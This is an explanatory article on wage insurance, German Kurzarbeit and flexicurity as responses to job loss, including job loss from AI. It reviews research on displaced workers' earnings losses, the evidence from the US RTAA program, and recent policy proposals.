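# Wage insurance, short-time work and flexicurity as responses to job loss from AI

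## What workers lose when a job disappears

Wage insurance, short-time work and flexicurity are public schemes that protect workers against job loss. Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of workers who lose one job and take another at a lower wage. Short-time work replaces part of the pay that employees lose when their employer cuts hours instead of jobs. Germany's Kurzarbeit is the best-known version. Flexicurity, usually associated with Denmark, makes it easy to dismiss workers, pays high benefits to those dismissed, and combines help in finding work with pressure to take it. Governments designed these schemes to deal with recessions, factory closures and foreign competition. Artificial intelligence has brought new interest in them, and *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) lists it among the technologies likely to keep disrupting work and to call for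 new policies on job loss.

Most rich countries already have unemployment insurance (UI), which pays time-limited benefits to people out of work, usually from payroll contributions. The case for anything more depends on what workers lose with a job and how much of that loss UI leaves uncovered.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated that there are about 9 million layoffs a quarter in the United States and judged that many of them, perhaps most, cause no great hardship. The heavy losses fall on displaced workers, who lose an established job because their employer eliminates it. In administrative records, economists usually identify them as employees with at least three years' service who leave a firm while its workforce shrinks by 30 percent or more. That rule excludes most people who quit or were dismissed for poor work.

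### How large the losses are, and how long they last

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania, where Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings a year. The working paper behind the article (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of the state's workforce from 1974 to 1986. It compared people who lost their jobs between 1980 and 1986, after six or more years with one employer, with similar people who kept theirs. Six years after the layoff, the displaced workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than they would have otherwise, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their earnings had started to fall three years before the layoff, and in their last quarter on the job were already about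 $1,000 below what they would otherwise have been. An estimate based on only one year of earlier pay would have put the loss at little more than half its true size.

Davis and von Wachter studied job loss across the United States, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 for men aged 50 or younger who had worked at firms with at least 50 employees. In the first year, men displaced in a recession earned 39 percent less than their former pay would predict, and men displaced in an expansion earned 25 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the shortfall was still 15 to 20 percent for the recession group and about 10 percent for the expansion group.

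They added up twenty years of lost earnings, discounted at 5 percent a year, so that a dollar lost in the eleventh year counts as about 61 cents. A man displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. The second decade is partly extrapolated, because the records stop in 2008, too early to follow men laid off around 2000 for twenty years. Even so, the contrast is hard to explain away. The state of the labor market at the time of the layoff determines how far earnings fall at first, and they then recover at about the same slow pace in good times and bad. This matters for any shock that puts many people out of work at once.

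The Pennsylvania study may overstate the losses because it compares displaced workers with people who kept their jobs through 1986, and some of the displaced would have lost their jobs later anyway. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) compared each displaced man in Germany with a similar worker, whether or not that worker later lost his own job. The pairs worked in the same broad industry and were matched on age, schooling, job tenure, past wage and size of employer. Annual earnings fell by a little under 30 percent in the year of the layoff and were still about 15 percent lower ten years later. The published article (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining 2023) reports that losses nearly double in downturns. Displaced workers in Germany have lasting losses similar to those in the United States, even though Germany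 has a stronger safety net and less inequality.

These samples lean towards men in steady jobs at larger employers, although the German team found very similar results for women. They also include fewer office workers than would be ideal for studying job loss from AI. In Pennsylvania, five years after the layoff, workers from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year and workers from finance and services were losing $2,530. White-collar workers displaced in the 1980s therefore lost much less, but nobody can be sure that their losses would stay that small if demand for office skills fell everywhere at once.

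### Where the money goes

Part of the loss is time without work. In the year after a layoff, displaced workers in Germany worked about 95 fewer days than similar workers who were not laid off. The gap shrank as people found jobs, but in the long run it was still about 30 days a year. That figure counts people who left the labor force or became self-employed as not working.

Most of the long-run loss comes from lower pay in the next job. In Germany, the daily wages of workers who lost their jobs fell by 8 to 9 percent and were still about 6 percent down many years later. Among those who stayed in the labor market, lower wages accounted for about two thirds of the long-term loss in earnings. Wages fell further for people who were out of work longer. Men who found work at once started on about 5 percent less, and most of that gap closed with time. Men who were out for one to three months started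 on about 10 percent less and were still 6 percent down after five years. Economists call this duration dependence, meaning that job offers and offered wages fall the longer someone is out of work. For example, an accountant might get five interviews in the first month and one in the tenth. Some of the pattern must reflect who stays unemployed, since the people employers most want find work first. But Schmieder and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which isolates the effect of time out of work and agrees with the pattern.

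Studies disagree about why the next job pays less. Some employers pay more than others for the same person, and a worker who leaves such an employer loses the premium. In Germany this explains most of the average wage loss. Displaced workers moved to workplaces that paid everyone about 6 percent less, and those whose old employers ranked higher in pay fell further. But in Washington state, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, attributed only 17 percent of the losses of people displaced in the Great Recession to employer premiums. Seventy percent of these workers had moved to firms that paid as well as the old one or better, yet their wages still fell. More than half of the wage loss came from the end of a good match, meaning the extra value a particular person has in a particular job.

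Another part of the loss comes from skills that are useful in only one line of work. Pennsylvania factory workers who found new jobs outside manufacturing earned 38 percent less than expected, compared with 18 to 20 percent less for those who stayed in the sector. But workers who returned to the same industry also lost 20 percent, so the loss of trade skills cannot explain the whole drop in earnings. A technology that shrinks an entire occupation would presumably push more people into the group with the 38 percent loss.

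Each scheme addresses a different part of the loss. UI pays only for the months without work, which is why German benefits replaced only about 25 percent of what displaced workers lost. Flexicurity also insures the time out of work, at a higher rate, and adds active labor market policy (job-search help, retraining, subsidized jobs and conditions on benefits) to shorten that time and repair skills. Wage insurance compensates for lower wages in a new job, but the American version paid for at most two years, while the losses last fifteen or more. Short-time work aims to prevent the loss by keeping employer and employee together, which preserves the wage premium and the match, and it compensates for the missing hours in the meantime. If the Washington findings are the better guide, the match is the most valuable thing a displaced worker loses, and short-time work is the only one of these schemes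 that can preserve it, provided the job still has a future.

### Why private insurers do not sell this cover

There is hardly any market for insurance against losing a job. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, mentions two American attempts to sell it. PayCheck Guardian began selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, after its customers proved to know their own job prospects better than the company did. IncomeAssure sold a supplement to state unemployment benefits, which Hendren estimates was marked up more than 500 percent over the actuarially fair price.

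Insurance against job loss is prone to adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract the people most likely to claim. Suppose a policy pays $10,000 if the buyer loses their job. Of 100 possible buyers, 90 have a 2 percent risk, and ten who have heard rumors of a closure have an average risk of 32 percent. The average risk across all 100 is 5 percent, so the insurer must charge $500 to break even. The 90 safer workers can each expect only $200 in payouts, and even if they would pay 60 percent more than the policy is worth to them, their limit is $320. Once they drop out, the price for the remaining ten has to rise to $3,200, and the least worried of those ten begin to leave too.

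Hendren tested whether workers know enough about their own risk to produce this spiral. A long-running survey of Americans over 50 asks those in work how likely they are to lose their job within twelve months. Their answers predicted who did, even among people with the same industry, occupation, wage, tenure and age, which is roughly all that an insurer could check. Households also acted on this knowledge, cutting food spending by 2.7 percent one to two years before the earner lost the job, while pay was still unchanged. From such responses, Hendren calculated that people would pay a markup of up to about 60 percent for cover, assuming a moderate dislike of risk. Because the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the most likely to buy, an insurer would need a markup of at least 70 percent to break even, and more than 300 percent on the central estimates.

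Insurers also face moral hazard, which means that people behave differently because they are insured. For example, a laid-off worker with full coverage might wait a month before looking for a job. Moral hazard makes insurance more expensive, but Hendren argues that it cannot eliminate the market by itself. The first dollar of coverage is worth a lot to a worried worker and barely changes how that worker behaves, so some small policy should still sell.

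His evidence concerns insurance against losing the job. Hyman and colleagues think the same private knowledge is a likely obstacle to wage insurance. They add that a worker facing ten years of lower pay could in principle borrow against later earnings, but can't pledge future labor as collateral the way a homeowner pledges a house. Student lenders face the same problem. A government can avoid adverse selection by making everyone pay in, including workers whose jobs are safe, but this does not reduce moral hazard in public schemes.

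### Protecting income and keeping people moving

In advanced economies, about 15 percent of jobs disappear every year and about as many new ones open. In *Labor market insurance policies in the XXI century*, Boeri and Cahuc (2022) regard this turnover as essential to productivity growth. Every scheme that cushions people against turnover may also slow or misdirect it, and the schemes differ mainly in where this happens.

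Policymakers adjust UI through the replacement rate, which is benefits (or new earnings) as a share of previous earnings. Someone who earned $1,000 a week and draws $400 has a rate of 40 percent. Hendren puts the typical American rate at 30 to 40 percent. A higher rate protects income better but also raises the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a job seeker accepts an offer. A bookkeeper who turns down $45,000 but would take $48,000 has a reservation wage between the two. Holding out can lead to a better job, but because of duration dependence, it can also leave the worker with worse offers than the one they refused.

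Hyman and colleagues illustrate wage insurance with a worker who earned $50,000, finds a job at $40,000 and receives half the difference, or $5,000 a year. While the subsidy lasts, the new job in effect pays $45,000. By making each offer worth more, the subsidy lowers the reservation wage (the lowest pay a worker will accept) and gives people reason to search harder and start sooner. The risk is that they settle for work below their abilities and are still in it when the subsidy ends.

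Under short-time work, the moral hazard is mostly on the employer's side. A firm can claim support for hours it would have cut anyway, or keep its staff working and report cuts that never took place, which is harder to detect when people work from home. The standard remedy is experience rating, which charges employers more when their workers have drawn more benefits, so a firm that puts 200 people on short hours this year pays a higher contribution next year. Boeri and Cahuc favor this but warn that charging firms too soon will sink small ones that are short of cash and genuinely need the support. Even without abuse, growing firms cannot hire workers who stay on half-time in declining ones, and the protection goes mainly to permanent staff rather than to people on temporary contracts or looking for a first job.

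Boeri and Cahuc observe that governments tend to subsidize short-time work where dismissing workers is slow and expensive, and to spend little or nothing on it where dismissal is cheap. Flexicurity allows easy dismissal but tries to make it less frightening by insuring workers' incomes. The risk that generous benefits will discourage people from looking for work is therefore greatest under flexicurity, which is why recipients must search for jobs and take part in training.

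| Scheme | Who receives the money | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who have taken a lower-paid job | After they start the new job, for a limited time | Part of the gap between the old wage and the new one |
| Short-time work | Employees whose hours the employer has cut, often through the employer, which pays first and claims the money back | While business is temporarily slack, up to a maximum period | Part of the pay for the hours not worked |
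| Flexicurity | Dismissed workers without a job | While they look for work or retrain, up to a time limit | A high share of previous earnings, on condition that they search or train |

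## The case for wage insurance

Unemployment insurance stops paying when a person finds work, and wage insurance starts paying at that point. Most of the argument for wage insurance comes from this difference in timing. Hyman and colleagues write the scheme as a formula, in which w₀ is the worker's old pay, w is the pay in the new job and φ is the share of the gap that the government covers. If w is less than w₀, the worker's income from the new job is

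w + φ(w₀ − w)

If the new job pays as much as the old one or more, there is no subsidy and the worker simply earns w.

Suppose φ is one half, as it was in the American program. The worker who goes from $50,000 to $40,000 then gets $5,000 a year. If the same person could find only a $30,000 job, the subsidy would be $10,000 and total pay $40,000. At $20,000, total pay would be $35,000. With the subsidy, offers between $20,000 and $50,000 are therefore worth between $35,000 and $50,000, and the lowest offers gain the most.

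The formula also reduces the reward for finding better pay. A worker who negotiates the new salary up from $40,000 to $42,000 loses $1,000 of subsidy and so keeps only half of the raise. While the payments last, wage insurance works like a 50 percent tax on any raise that leaves the worker below the old wage. Critics therefore worry that people will settle for poor jobs.

### How the subsidy changes a job search

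Hyman and colleagues use a standard model of job search, which goes back to McCall (1970), to work out what a person would do under this formula. An unemployed worker receives a benefit b each period and chooses how hard to search. Searching harder raises λ, the chance of getting an offer that period, but has a cost, c(λ), that rises faster as effort increases. The worker accepts only offers above the reservation wage, r.

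At exactly r, the worker doesn't mind whether to accept or keep looking. If S(w) is the pay from a job at wage w including any subsidy, this gives

S(r) − b + c(λ) = λ × β/(1 − β) × G

The left side is the cost of refusing the job, which is the pay forgone, minus the benefit the worker keeps drawing, plus the cost of more searching. The right side is the worker's expected gain from refusing. G is the average amount by which the next offer beats this one, counting worse offers as zero. The fraction β/(1 − β) converts a gain per period into its value over all later periods, with β slightly below one because people value later money slightly less. The model treats both the new job and the subsidy as permanent.

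Wage insurance raises the cost of waiting for a better job and reduces the gain. Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 is drawing benefits of $20,000 a year and has an offer of $36,000. By waiting six months, the worker could get one of $44,000. Without wage insurance, waiting costs $8,000 (half a year's pay minus half a year's benefits) and brings in $8,000 more each year afterwards, so it pays for itself after a year in the better job. With wage insurance that covers half the lost pay, the first offer is worth $43,000 and the second $47,000. Waiting now costs $11,500 and brings in only $4,000 more a year, so the worker needs almost three years to come out ahead. Many people who would have held out for the second job will take the first, because wage insurance has lowered their reservation wage.

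The subsidy makes people search harder because each offer is worth more. To the same worker, a $40,000 job is $20,000 a year better than living on benefits, and the subsidy makes it $25,000 better. In the model, people increase their search effort until the extra chance of an offer no longer justifies it, so they search harder when offers are more valuable. Both changes shorten the time out of work.

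A re-employment bonus, a fixed sum for anyone who finds a job quickly, also rewards effort. But it pays the same whatever the new wage is, so it does less for people who get only low-wage offers. American experiments with these bonuses produced much smaller gains in employment than Hyman and colleagues found for wage insurance. The bonuses were about a tenth the size of the average wage insurance payment, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better per dollar.

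Duration dependence, the fall in wage offers as people stay out of work, strengthens the case for wage insurance. As offers fall, people gain less from searching and tend to search less. Wage insurance counteracts this because the subsidy grows as offers shrink. Hyman and colleagues built a fuller version of the model, in which the subsidy and unemployment benefits run out and wage offers fall by about 2.4 percent for every quarter without work. When they removed the fall in offers, wage insurance still reduced time out of work, but the reduction was about 40 percent smaller.

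### From the 1980s proposals to a federal program

The earliest proposal that Hyman and colleagues found is from Lawrence and co-authors in 1984. Lawrence and the economist Robert Litan made another in 1986, and Litan argued for wage insurance again with Kletzer in 2001. They expected it to help people leave shrinking industries for growing ones, as well as return to work quickly. A machinist who starts again in a hospital supply firm earns a beginner's wage, and the subsidy would cover part of the difference from the old wage while the machinist learned the new trade on the job. A federal commission on the trade deficit in 2000 and the White House in 2016 made the same argument.

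Most of the proposals would have subsidized about half the loss for a couple of years. One of the few with a cost estimate is Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard and co-authors, 2005). It proposed covering half the earnings loss of full-time workers who had permanently lost their jobs and found worse-paid ones, up to $10,000 a year for two years, at an estimated cost of about $3.5 billion a year. Displaced workers of any age would have qualified, whether trade, technology or something else had eliminated their jobs.

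The program the United States adopted was much narrower. It began in 2002 as a pilot within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program for workers displaced by foreign competition. The pilot required workers to find a new job within 26 weeks and to choose between wage insurance and retraining with extended unemployment benefits. Few workers took it up, and many had never heard of it. In 2009 a permanent version, Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA), dropped the deadline. The change mattered because more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, according to a revised version of the study by Hyman and colleagues.

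RTAA paid up to half the gap between the old wage and the new one, for no more than two years and up to $10,000 in total. The worker had to be at least 50 when starting the new job, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000. From 2009 to 2011 the dollar limits were $12,000 and $55,000. The age rule was there because older workers have fewer years left to use new skills and so gain less from retraining. The two-year period began when the worker started the new job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. For example, someone whose benefits ended after six months and who found work after a year had 18 months of subsidy left.

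A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $10,000 over two years, which was the cap and half of the lost pay. If the new job paid $30,000, the subsidy ran out after one year and replaced a quarter of the two-year loss. But 85 percent of recipients never reached the cap, because they lost less than $10,000 a year or drew the subsidy for less than two years. For office workers, the pay ceiling matters more than the cap. An analyst whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing from RTAA, despite losing four times as much as the worker in the first example. Under the 2005 plan, the analyst would have received $10,000 a year, a quarter of the gap.

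RTAA was a small program that paid a little over 30,000 people an average of about $5,600 each between 2009 and 2021. TAA ran only until 2022, so RTAA is now of interest mainly for its effects on the people who qualified.

### Measuring the effect at age 50

Hyman and colleagues used the age rule as a natural experiment. Two people who lost their jobs in the same plant closure, one aged 49 and the other 51, should have had similar prospects, except that only the older one could claim wage insurance on starting a new job. If employment jumps at 50, the scheme is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They fit one line to the outcomes of people below the cutoff and another to the outcomes of those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

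They linked TAA records to quarterly earnings data from 24 states and the District of Columbia. The sample had 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms who had lost their jobs by the end of 2013. Each had earned at least $3,000 a quarter in the second year before the layoff and spent at least a full quarter without work after it. Workers at certified plants, where the Department of Labor had approved a TAA petition, were 45 years old on average and had been earning about $45,000 a year. Only 17 percent had a college degree.

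Workers become eligible for wage insurance at 50, but federal disability insurance also becomes easier to get at that age, which draws some people out of work. Hyman and colleagues therefore added a second control group of 48,500 workers whose TAA petitions the department had denied. These workers faced the same change in disability rules at 50 but had no right to wage insurance. Subtracting the jump among the denied workers from the jump among the certified ones should isolate the effect of wage insurance.

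About half of the estimated effect of wage insurance on earnings comes from subtracting the result for denied workers. Two years after the layoff, certified workers just over 50 had earnings that were 7.0 percentage points higher, as a share of their old pay, than those just under 50, counting people without work as earning nothing. Among denied workers, the older group's earnings were 7.1 points lower. The estimated effect is the difference, about 14 points. The denied group also accounts for about half of the estimated effect on employment, which was 8.8 points higher just over the age cutoff among certified workers and 7.7 points lower among denied workers.

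This would be a problem if disability insurance attracted denied workers more strongly than certified ones. That was plausible, because certified workers could draw extended unemployment benefits for up to three years while they retrained, so they had less need for disability payments. Hyman and colleagues tested this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again and the wage insurance rules stay the same. Employment and earnings among certified workers fell sharply at 55, by about as much as among denied workers at 50. This suggests that the comparison with denied workers does not overstate the pull of disability insurance. Even without that comparison, certified workers show a clear gain at 50.

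Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years after a layoff. This effect then shrank and had disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but eligible workers were still earning more at that point. Not counting the subsidy, they earned $18,260 more over the four years than workers just too young to qualify, an increase of about 27 percent.

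| Outcome over four years | Workers just under 50 | Change from eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, without the subsidy | $68,630 | +$18,260 |
| Time until the first new job | 5.9 quarters | 1.0 quarter less |
| Total time out of work | 7.2 quarters | 1.3 quarters less |
| Share who found any new job | 80 percent | No clear change |
| Earnings in the first full quarter of the new job | $7,929 | No clear change |
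| Share who changed industry | 69 percent | No clear change |

Hyman and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the extra money to a greater chance of having a job and the rest to higher earnings among people who had one. Those higher earnings appeared mainly in the fourth year. Employment rose because people returned to work about three months sooner, not because more people eventually found a job.

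These figures cover everyone who was eligible, whether or not they received a payment. Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of eligibility because the offer of a subsidy can change a person's job search even if they never receive it. Someone may search harder because of wage insurance, find a job that pays more than the old one and never claim anything. Such jobs are common enough to matter, since 32 percent of workers under 50 who found new jobs either earned more than before or earned too much to have qualified.

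### Do people settle for worse jobs?

In the data, workers eligible for wage insurance did not end up in worse-paid jobs, as they should have if the insurance lowered their reservation wage. Their earnings in the first full quarter of the new job were $338 higher than those of ineligible workers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their new employers were about as old and as large as those of ineligible workers, and pay grew at a similar rate in both groups. Eligible workers also did not cluster just below the $50,000 limit, as they would have if they were holding down their pay to keep the subsidy.

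Hyman and colleagues attribute this to duration dependence, meaning that job offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. Eligible workers may accept lower pay than they otherwise would, but they start considering offers earlier, when the offers are better. The drop is especially large at the beginning. People who had been out of work for two quarters replaced much less of their old pay than people who had been out for one, and the insurance raised the share who went back after only one quarter. The better offers would then roughly offset workers' willingness to accept lower pay.

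This evidence is good but imprecise. The margin of error on first-quarter earnings is wide enough to allow a fall of about 11 percent. Hyman and colleagues ran a tighter test by predicting pay from each new employer's age, size and industry, and could rule out a decline of more than about 3 percent on that measure. So the insurance did not push people towards low-paying employers, though it may have pushed some into lower-paid jobs at ordinary employers.

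The evidence gives less support to the hope that wage insurance would move people into growing industries. About 69 percent of workers without the insurance changed industry within four years, and eligible workers were no more likely to do so or to take a job in a different county. Age may be one reason, since a 50-year-old has perhaps fifteen years to earn back the cost of starting again in a new field, while a 30-year-old has at least twice as long. A scheme open to younger people might therefore produce more switching, but a comparison of people on either side of 50 cannot show whether it would.

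### How far to trust the result

The estimated effect may be too large. The average recipient got $5,600, and many eligible workers got nothing, yet the average eligible worker earned over $18,000 more. Hyman and colleagues checked whether job search theory could explain this by running their fuller model with the program's actual rules. In the model, wage insurance shortened the time to a new job by 0.46 to 0.58 of a quarter, or six to seven and a half weeks, while the estimate from the data is a full quarter. They consider the two consistent because the model's result is within the estimate's margin of error. But if the model is more accurate than the point estimate, wage insurance shortens the time to a new job by only about half as much as estimated.

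Their main sample also covers only about half of the certified petitions. Hyman and colleagues selected the kinds of layoff where they expected many workers to know about wage insurance and claim it, because workers can't respond to a scheme they don't know about. When they loosened or tightened this selection, the gain in four-year earnings ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000. A new scheme might match their main estimate if it were better publicized than the pilot, but it would do worse if it were as little known.

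Other checks are more reassuring. The effect did not differ measurably by sex, race or education, and it was about the same in counties with high and low unemployment. One concern about TAA workers is that their unusually generous unemployment benefits gave them more reason to delay returning to work, which left more delay for wage insurance to reduce. In the model, cutting those benefits from ten quarters to the usual two reduced the effect of wage insurance by at most 7 percent.

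The larger uncertainty is what would happen if wage insurance covered many more workers. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for RTAA, and employers did not know who they were, so firms had no reason to change the wages they offered. If every displaced worker had the insurance, an employer could offer $38,000 instead of $40,000, knowing that the worker would lose only half the difference, and some of the public money would end up with the firm. Eligible workers who return sooner may also take jobs that other people would have filled. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out these effects.

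RTAA raised employment more, and sooner, than training, job-search assistance or subsidies to employers did on average in a review by Card and others (2018). Hyman and colleagues estimate that it also saved the government more than it cost. Two earlier trials, in Canada and Germany, had much weaker effects, but their rules made the payments harder to claim.

Wage insurance does little as compensation. A worker who earns $10,000 a year less for ten years loses $100,000, and RTAA would have paid back only $10,000 of it. The stronger argument is that a fairly small payment is enough of an incentive to get people back to work before their prospects deteriorate.

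### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply this argument to AI. Robert Litan made one of them in autumn 2026, four decades after the 1986 proposal. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the details and costs of what Brookings calls a novel strategy to protect workers from disruption caused by AI.

Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, propose federal wage insurance as part of a wider program from Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington. Their example is a 56-year-old who loses a job to automation and finds another at a much lower wage. Anyone "over a certain age" who has to take a lower-paid job because of AI would receive temporary federal payments covering part of the lost pay. Like earlier advocates, they argue that the payments would soften the loss and encourage a quick return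 to work. The plan would also set a national minimum for unemployment benefits and extend support automatically when layoffs surge.

Third Way's plan is a sketch that does not specify the qualifying age, how much of the wage gap the payments would cover or for how long. It sets no cap and gives no cost estimate. Its only dollar figures are for the taxes that would fund the whole program, including about $40 billion a year from taxing investment income more like wages. The 2005 Brookings plan would have cost less than a tenth of that, in the dollars of the time, to cover displaced full-time workers of every age. But that estimate assumed an ordinary number of layoffs, and an AI plan is meant to handle an unusually large number.

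Restricting the payments to jobs lost "due to AI" would require somebody to decide what caused each layoff, a difficulty the 2005 plan avoided. TAA investigators had to make such decisions about imports, and even with the power to demand confidential company records, they needed a good deal of judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Identifying the effects of AI would be harder still. If an insurer installs a claims-handling system, loses two large customers and cuts 80 clerks in the same quarter, it may be impossible to tell how many of the 80 lost their jobs to the software, and the clerks need the same help whatever the cause.

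The rules on age and pay would matter as much as the cause of job loss. The evidence on RTAA comes from people around 50 who mostly had no degree and earned about $45,000. If Third Way's plan copied RTAA's $50,000 ceiling on new pay, it would exclude many of the professionals whose work AI can now do. Raising the ceiling would include them, but nobody has measured how people with much higher earnings and savings respond to such a subsidy. They can wait longer for a good offer, so the subsidy might do less to speed their return to work, or it might do more because there is more delay to reduce.

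Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) proposes AI Adjustment Insurance, which would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance together. The American pilot, by contrast, made workers choose between them. Marinescu intends the package for a future in which AI raises unemployment only temporarily and the task is to replace lost income and get people into other work. If AI instead left large numbers of people permanently without work, Marinescu would shift the emphasis from insurance to an income guarantee.

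Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which describes AI as a potential general substitute for human labor and sorts its recommendations by how severe the disruption turns out to be. According to *Economic Stabilizers*, an article about the framework in the newsletter The Job, the company recommends wage insurance, training grants and looser occupational licensing for the milder scenario. This fits how wage insurance works, since it makes a lower-paid job more attractive but cannot create one. Even with TAA's support, about a fifth of the workers near the age cutoff found no new job within four years, and wage insurance paid them nothing.

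## The case for short-time work

Short-time work is meant to prevent job losses, while wage insurance starts paying after a worker has lost a job. The case for short-time work therefore depends on whether the jobs it protects would otherwise have been lost and are worth keeping.

### How Kurzarbeit works

The *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld* (2026), a leaflet from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), sets out the rules for employers. Any employer with at least one employee can apply. If the staff have an elected works council, the employer must first agree the shorter hours with it in writing. The employer then notifies the agency, which normally pays nothing for the months before the notice arrived.

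The loss of work must have an economic cause, such as a fall in orders, or result from an unavoidable event, such as a flood or a pandemic closure. At least a third of the staff must lose more than 10 percent of their gross pay in the month. Once the firm meets that threshold, employees who lose less can also draw the allowance.

The firm must also have tried to avoid the cut. Many German employees bank extra hours in working-time accounts, and the firm generally has to run these down first. It also has to have employees take leftover vacation before it expires and, where practicable, build up inventory or move people to busier departments.

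Finally, the loss of work must be temporary, with a reasonable prospect of a return to full hours. This condition matters most for AI. Automation can count as an economic cause if general economic developments lie behind it, but a loss that comes only from the way a firm organizes its work does not. A bank whose back office has half its usual work for four months during a change of systems might qualify. It would not qualify if it intended to close the office, and an employer that decides to shut a plant normally loses the allowance from the day of the decision.

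Employees receive 60 percent of the net pay they have lost, or 67 percent if they have a child. The employer calculates the allowance, pays it with the wages and has three months to claim it back. The employer alone pays the health, long-term care and pension insurance contributions for the hours not worked, calculated on 80 percent of the lost gross pay.

If an employer halves the hours of a single, childless employee who earns €4,000 a month, net pay falls by less than half, from about €2,700 to about €1,550, because the lower wage is taxed much more lightly. The allowance is 60 percent of the €1,150 difference.

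| Per month, rounded | Full hours | Half hours under Kurzarbeit |
|---|---|---|
| Gross wage | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| Net wage | €2,700 | €1,550 |
| Allowance | none | €690 |
| Employee takes home | €2,700 | €2,240 |
| Total cost to the employer | €4,840 | €3,060 |

The employee works half the usual hours and takes home 83 percent of the old net pay. The employer still pays 63 percent of the old labor cost, because it owes about €640 in contributions for the hours not worked, as well as the wage and the usual contributions of about 21 percent. This gives the firm a reason to return to full hours as soon as it can.

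A firm can normally draw the allowance for up to 12 months and can start again after a three-month gap. The government can extend the limit to 24 months when conditions across the labor market are exceptional. It has done so, and the limit returns to 12 months on January 1, 2027, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025* (2025), an instruction to the agency's staff.

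Workers already under notice cannot receive the Kurzarbeit allowance, nor can those in very small part-time jobs. Firms that only hire out temporary staff cannot apply. The agency can offer people on Kurzarbeit other work, and those who refuse a suitable job without good reason can lose the allowance for up to twelve weeks.

### Why firms dismiss people they will need again

Suppose the employee in the example designs machines, and the work is worth €4,840 a month at full hours, the same as it costs the firm. Orders then fall by half, and finding and training a replacement later would cost €20,000. If the firm keeps the designer on full pay, it loses €2,420 a month, so this is cheaper than dismissing and rehiring only if orders recover within about eight months. Under Kurzarbeit the firm loses €640 a month, so keeping the designer is cheaper for up to 31 months, which is longer than the scheme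 allows.

A firm that is sure of recovering in six months should keep the designer even without help, because keeping the designer until then costs €14,500 and hiring a replacement costs €20,000. But a small supplier with two months' cash and a bank that won't lend will dismiss the designer anyway. The supplier then has to pay for a replacement, and the designer loses a job that was still viable. Short-time work can prevent this, but it works less well for firms that are almost out of money, because they have to pay the allowance first and claim it back afterwards.

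The firm could in principle cut hours and pay without a subsidy, but contracts and collective agreements often rule that out, and an employee whose income suddenly fell by 40 percent would start looking for another job. The employees with the best chances of finding one would leave first, and they are the ones the firm most wants to keep.

Firms also ignore much of what a layoff costs the worker. If the designer fared like the displaced German men whom Schmieder and colleagues followed, the loss would still be about €7,200 in the tenth year. The firm doesn't bear this loss, so even an employer with plenty of cash will dismiss more people than it would if it did. The argument is much weaker if the job is gone for good, because there is no rehiring cost to save and short-time work only delays the designer's search for new work.

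### Evidence that it saves jobs

Simply comparing firms that use short-time work with firms that don't is misleading, because the firms that use it were already in more trouble. The two best-known studies deal with this problem in different ways.

*Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) studies an Italian scheme that was open only to firms with more than 15 employees, and only in some industries. It compares how firms just above and just below the size limit fared after the 2008 crisis, then checks whether the same gap appeared in industries that the scheme did not cover, where firm size should have made no difference. In firms that used short-time work, each employee worked about 40 percent fewer hours than they would have otherwise, and the number of employees was higher by a similar proportion. At those rates, a firm that would have shrunk to 14 people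 at full hours would instead keep about 20 people at three fifths of their hours.

That is a very large effect, but it applies to firms with around 15 employees in a deep recession. Small firms find it harder to borrow, so they probably gain more from the scheme than large ones do. Giupponi and Landais also think that, without support, firms that are short of cash and unable to adjust wages and hours keep too few workers, which fits the argument above. They were much less favorable about short-time work when the fall in demand persisted.

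*Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession* (Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) compares Swiss workplaces whose cantons approved their applications for short-time work with workplaces whose cantons refused them. The approved workplaces sent fewer people into unemployment and were more likely to survive. Later dismissals did not cancel out the difference, so the scheme prevented layoffs rather than just delaying them. Kopp and Siegenthaler calculate that savings on unemployment benefits may have covered the scheme's cost. The comparison is imperfect because cantons presumably refused some firms for their poor prospects. However, cantons also differ in how strictly they apply the rules, so some firms were refused mainly because of their location.

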